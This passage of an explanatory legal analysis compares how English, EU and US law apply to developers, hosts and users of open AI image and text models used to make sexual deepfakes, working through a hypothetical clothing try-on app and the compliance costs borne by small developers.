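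In late August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked this offence as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Only ministers can bring it into force, through regulations, and the Act sets no date for this. Making, possessing and sharing the images is already illegal.

The words "for use" keep general image software lawful. Stability AI made Stable Diffusion for creating pictures of all kinds, and a person who trains it on abuse images adapts it for another purpose. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse imagery. Courts will apply the words of the Act, not this policy statement, but the two seem consistent. Ministers can also authorise organisations to possess these tools for testing. Without that permission, a well-meaning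 safety researcher could commit the offence.

Hosts are protected from liability for both offences if they don't know what a user has uploaded and promptly remove or block it once they find out. In 2025 Hugging Face left some deepfake models online after journalists had sent it links to them. A British hub that did the same today would lose this protection, although prosecutors would still have to prove the offence. Prosecuting an American company would be harder, because the Act's rule on conduct abroad covers British nationals and organisations formed under British law.

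Britain also punishes the people who use the tools. Another set of offences took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. They cover creating a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent and, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, requesting one. Asking a stranger on 4chan to make such a picture is therefore also a crime.

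Similar rules have applied to hacking tools for longer. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer offence. Security testers can share their tools with one another, but a British developer who kept ARTEX online after learning of the attacks would have risked prosecution. A newer offence may matter more for text models with their safeguards removed. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, that Act makes it a crime to develop or offer chatbots that generate certain prohibited content.

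### Federal and state law in the United States

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open models and lets developers choose between an open and a closed release. It recommends better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and encourages small businesses to adopt open models. The plan is a policy statement and exempts nobody from any law.

The main federal law on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of 2025, applies to pictures and the people who share them. Publishing a realistic fake intimate picture of an adult without their consent can bring two years in prison, or three if the person is a child. Since May 2026, websites that mainly host users' content have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to look for identical copies.

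Hugging Face may well count as such a website. If an adapter's page displayed a fake nude of a real woman, she could demand that the site remove the image, but the adapter could stay because it isn't a picture. Another federal law, Section 230, generally protects websites from civil claims over what users upload, but not from federal criminal charges.

Prosecutors can charge a toolmaker who knowingly helps criminals. In 2018 a federal court sentenced Taylor Huddleston to 33 months in prison for aiding computer intrusions. He had written NanoCore, a program for controlling other people's computers, and sold it on a forum popular with hackers. A maintainer who publishes a general library and knows nothing about a particular crime is in a very different position. A law against publishing such a library would also face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger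 v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

States have gone further. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties from January 2027. The clinic's fine-tuning run would use less than a billionth of California's computing threshold. Both laws could affect a large company that releases open weights, but not the volunteers who write software to run them.

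California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue people who knowingly or recklessly help to make or share them. The law presumes that a company is acting knowingly if it keeps supplying a deepfake pornography site for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. This could affect a hosting or payment company, and perhaps a hub that runs a nudification Space.

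Some bills introduced in the 2025–26 sessions would reach tools or hubs:

- The federal NO FAKES Act would create liability for products designed mainly to imitate specific people without permission. Its wording fits a celebrity adapter but not the library used to train it.
- A Minnesota bill would forbid the owner of a website or program to let people download or use it for nudification, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. A hub that offers such a download could be liable.
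- Senator Josh Hawley's bill to separate American AI from China's would ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics warned that downloading a DeepSeek model could become a crime, in which case a bill about trade would affect small developers far more than the other two.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so companies can't be sure which will remain in force.

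### A clothing app under three sets of rules

Suppose a volunteer publishes a free library for training image adapters. A start-up uses it to fine-tune an open image generator so that shoppers can upload a photo and see themselves in a new coat. The start-up sells the service to shops and publishes the whole app under an open licence. A man then downloads the app, gets around its restrictions, makes a fake nude of a colleague and posts it online.

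| | European Union | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | No duties under the AI Act | No offence | No specific duties |
| Start-up | Reasonable safeguards and marked images | Reasonable steps, if the app counts as an intimate-image generator | No federal duty to add safeguards; possible civil liability in California |
| Man who makes and posts the picture | National criminal law | Making and sharing are both crimes | Sharing is a federal crime |
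| Website that hosts the picture | Must act on notices of illegal content | Loses its protection if it ignores what it knows | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request |

A volunteer who publishes an open-source library has almost no legal duties anywhere, unless its instructions recommend using it to undress people in images. In England, a court could conclude from that recommendation that the volunteer had supplied the library for that use. If the volunteer turned the project into a business, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would also require them to handle security flaws. Non-profit foundations that support commercially used open-source software have lighter duties under the act, and regulators can't fine them for breaches.

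The start-up faces the hardest questions. The European Union explicitly allows try-on applications that don't expose intimate parts, but the start-up still has to consider foreseeable misuse. It could block nude output in the shops' version and keep sexual pictures out of its training data. For the downloadable version, only the second measure is hard to undo. In England, a picture of someone in underwear can also count as intimate, so a lingerie shop's version would need proof of consent even if it never produced a nude.

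A breach of the EU ban can cost up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a small company the limit is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €500,000 would pay at most €35,000. The colleague might also have a claim under new EU product-liability rules, which from 9 December 2026 cover software and medically recognised psychological harm. She would have to show that the app was defective and that the defect contributed to the harm. The rules exempt the volunteer, who supplied free software outside a business, but the start-up could be liable for a defect in the volunteer's code.

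In England, the man commits a crime as soon as he makes the picture without her consent, and in the United States he breaks the Take It Down Act when he posts it. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover his private use of the app. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such pictures where this is likely to cause serious harm, and some already do.

### Small developers' costs and the remaining gaps

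Small developers complain that compliance costs them more than it costs large companies, and as a share of income it does. A €5,000 legal review would cost the start-up 1 per cent of its turnover. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay for a thousand such reviews with 0.01 per cent of its turnover. If the start-up publishes worldwide, it also has to understand English and American law, and it can't ask the volunteer to do the paperwork.

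But the complaint is weaker when it concerns publishing tools or fine-tuning models. Nearly all small developers fall below the computing thresholds by a factor of thousands or more, and the exemptions cover most free components. The costs begin mainly when someone turns those components into a product for other people. A clinic's patients need accurate advice regardless of the size of the company that built the assistant, so being small is a good reason to give a company simpler paperwork and free guidance, but not to lower safety standards.

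The complaint that the law has gaps is stronger for files made to harm particular people. European regulators could pursue a company that runs a nudification Space but still have no clear power under the AI Act over the person who uploaded the adapter. England's wording closes that gap and puts little burden on honest developers.

Text models without safeguards are harder to regulate this way, because a ban on models that don't refuse requests would cover legitimate uses as well as ransomware. Laws against supplying tools for a particular crime avoid this problem, but prosecutors must prove what the supplier intended or believed.

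Prosecutors also have to find the supplier. Civitai's busiest celebrity-model account published less than 3 per cent of the models that Hawkins and colleagues counted there. Convicting its owner and deleting those models would have left the rest available, so prosecutions would have to work mainly by deterring other uploaders.
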